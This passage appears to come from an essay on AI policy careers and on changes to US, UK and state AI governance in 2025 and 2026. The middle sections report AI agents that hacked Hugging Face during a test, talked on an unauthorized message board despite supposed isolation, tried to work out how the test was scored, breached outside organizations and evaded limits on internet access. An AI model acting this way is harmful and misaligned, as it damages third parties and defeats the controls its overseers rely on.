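| US AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision; mostly career staff | Renamed in June 2025; still tests models |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | A regulation under a 2018 law | Still in place; easier licences for some chips |
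| Worldwide rule on chips and models, January 2025 | A regulation under the same law | Dropped in May 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Ministers' decision; civil servants | Renamed in February 2025; still tests models |
| California's SB 53 | A state law | In force since January 2026 |

The American institute nearly disappeared. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) judged that it was "effectively done for", because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Instead, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its stated purpose. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these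 standards". *The US AI policy landscape* describes a centre that still measures what American and rival countries' models can do, including whether people could misuse them or lose control of them.

Britain's institute went through changes of government and name, from "safety" to "security", without a similar scare, although it has no law behind it either. The Labour ministers who took office in July 2024 wanted to keep it, and the civil servants and researchers who ran it did not have to leave with the Conservatives. It was still testing leading models in September 2026, when The Next Web reported its findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the companies take part voluntarily, and the government's update on AI that month listed no bill on frontier models.

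The chip-export rule that the Examiner says the Trump administration rescinded was issued in Biden's final week and limited sales of chips to most of the world. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would drop the rule. Buchanan's controls of October 2022 remained, but the administration loosened them through licences. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a less powerful chip, to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow the much stronger H200 for 25%. By August 2026 these sales had not amounted to much. Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast that month, according to HotHardware, partly because Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

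The regulation and the two institutes that survived were all ones the next government could use. A law lasts longer than an order, but legal status does not fully explain what survived, since two regulations under the same law had opposite fates and neither institute had a law of its own. Ministers and appointees who cared little about extinction still wanted to know whether a Chinese model could write malware, and hawks in both parties liked the 2022 chip controls. Permanent staff then mattered because they kept the capacity in place while its purpose changed, which Biden's appointees could not do. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, traced 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI and found that most of the leading ones were at universities and think tanks, with some in industry.

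### The second surge

On 6 May 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the administration was close to adopting many of Biden's policies. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. Congress had ignored two licensing plans, and BIS had abandoned controls on AI models 13 months earlier, but a single cabinet member had now done something similar by letter. The takedown was temporary, and Anthropic released a new version of Fable on 1 September.

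Between 11 and 13 July, hackers broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the hackers were probably its own agents, AI systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

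Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites.

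These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than ChatGPT did, because they harmed identifiable organizations. The fit was imperfect, since the public learned of the Hugging Face attack before anyone could say that AI agents were responsible, and the full account took six weeks. The incidents also came as a series, which is how DeLeo and colleagues expected windows to open. The damage was far smaller than in the hacking disaster Kulveit imagined in 2022, but governments and companies still reacted.

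On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Four of the six companies had made voluntary promises to Biden in July 2023. The accord has even less legal force than Executive Order 14110 had, because that order at least instructed federal agencies. Whether the accord lasts depends on the signatories' continued interest.

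The public record of who shaped the accord is mostly a list of the people who signed it. No account of the drafting has been published, and there is no public evidence that anyone who had followed the positioning advice drafted it. Its contents resemble proposals that others had made in public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on 12 September for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to this. The AI governance field had proposed independent audits in 2023, but by 2026 the idea was too widespread for the field to claim as its own.

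The officials Axios named had not spent long in government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor, joined the administration in 2025, and Lutnick, who had run a financial firm, became Commerce Secretary that February. By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back from daily work and Krishnan was about to leave, so even people the president trusted held their positions for less than two years. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and his standing comes from finance and law.

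Ngo had predicted that decision-makers who were not concerned about AI early on would start to worry as the dangers became less speculative, and these officials partly fit that prediction. Early entrants contributed in less visible ways. CAISI and the British institute were staffed and running when the administration changed its mind, and METR had spent years learning to test agents before it had to investigate 1,200 of them. All three had built up skill in evaluating AI, which is different from seniority.

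### State laws

The binding American laws came from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026.

The July attack drew attention to SB 53, but the law may not cover it. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is legally unclear whether agents that attacked another company's servers during a hacking test meet that standard.

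The people behind these laws are easier to identify than those behind the accord. Wiener had been in the state senate since December 2016 and was mostly known for housing bills. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, is a computer scientist who took his seat in January 2023, and the legislature passed his bill about two and a half years later. CAIS's lobbying arm and Encode, a group that a high-school student founded in 2020, were sponsors of SB 1047, and Encode also sponsored SB 53. Members of the wider AI safety field therefore helped to write the laws that lasted, through open advocacy in state capitals rather than by working their way up in Washington.

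A policy window may open on an issue other than the one people prepared for. People who had prepared for catastrophic risks, for example, would have had little to add to two Illinois laws. One, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to disclose when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The other, from 2025, bans AI systems from providing therapy.

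State AI laws also face federal opposition. In June 2025 Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing many of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order to challenge such laws in court, attach conditions to federal money and propose a national framework that would override them. He can't cancel state laws by order, as he did Biden's AI order, but Congress could override them.

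### How the advice has changed

In November 2025, after the first reversals and before the attacks, 80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, and has since updated it. It still tells readers to prepare for policy windows by building expertise and contacts before an issue is "hot", and to stay flexible because nobody knows which offices will matter in five years. For example, it says COVID-19 turned long-standing biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* repeated the advice and suggested becoming the person officials consult when policy on a topic begins to move, especially on technical questions, where there may be few experts.

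The biggest change since 2019 is in the advice on how long to prepare. Bowerman imagined careers that might one day reach the important decisions. The 2025 guide says many people expect the most effective time to act will come quite soon. It advises anyone who thinks the key decisions will come within three to five years to work on AI earlier, choose a short or part-time master's degree over a law degree or doctorate, and look for fellowships that lead quickly into government. It also suggests jobs in Congress, where a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. A footnote adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. By August 2026, some people in the field were advising even less preparation than the guide does.

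The guide's advice on specializing has been inconsistent. The 2023 revision of Bowerman's article recommended unrelated work less strongly than before, but the 2025 guide warns beginners against "tunnel vision" and says that many worthwhile first jobs won't involve AI. The February article recommends career capital over specialization. A 23-year-old who expects decisive events by 2029 is therefore advised both to get close to AI sooner and not to insist on an AI job. The guide reconciles the two by suggesting that people learn how policy works in a general job and then "cash out" into a targeted one. That makes sense if the general job lasts a year or two, but less so if it lasts five.

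The guide now has a section on state governments, on the grounds that they often act faster than Congress and that one capable person can matter a great deal where few staff have technical expertise. It ranks California first among states and still lists the Executive Office of the President first among federal institutions. It also has more than the earlier advice on how party ties open and close opportunities.

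The February article treats party affiliation as a possible barrier but gives no advice about disclosing who pays for a fellowship. The 2025 guide names Horizon's fellowship among the quick routes into government, so some readers will join offices where a colleague has read the articles about the fellowship. A two-year placement that began in autumn 2026 would end in autumn 2028, weeks before the next presidential election.
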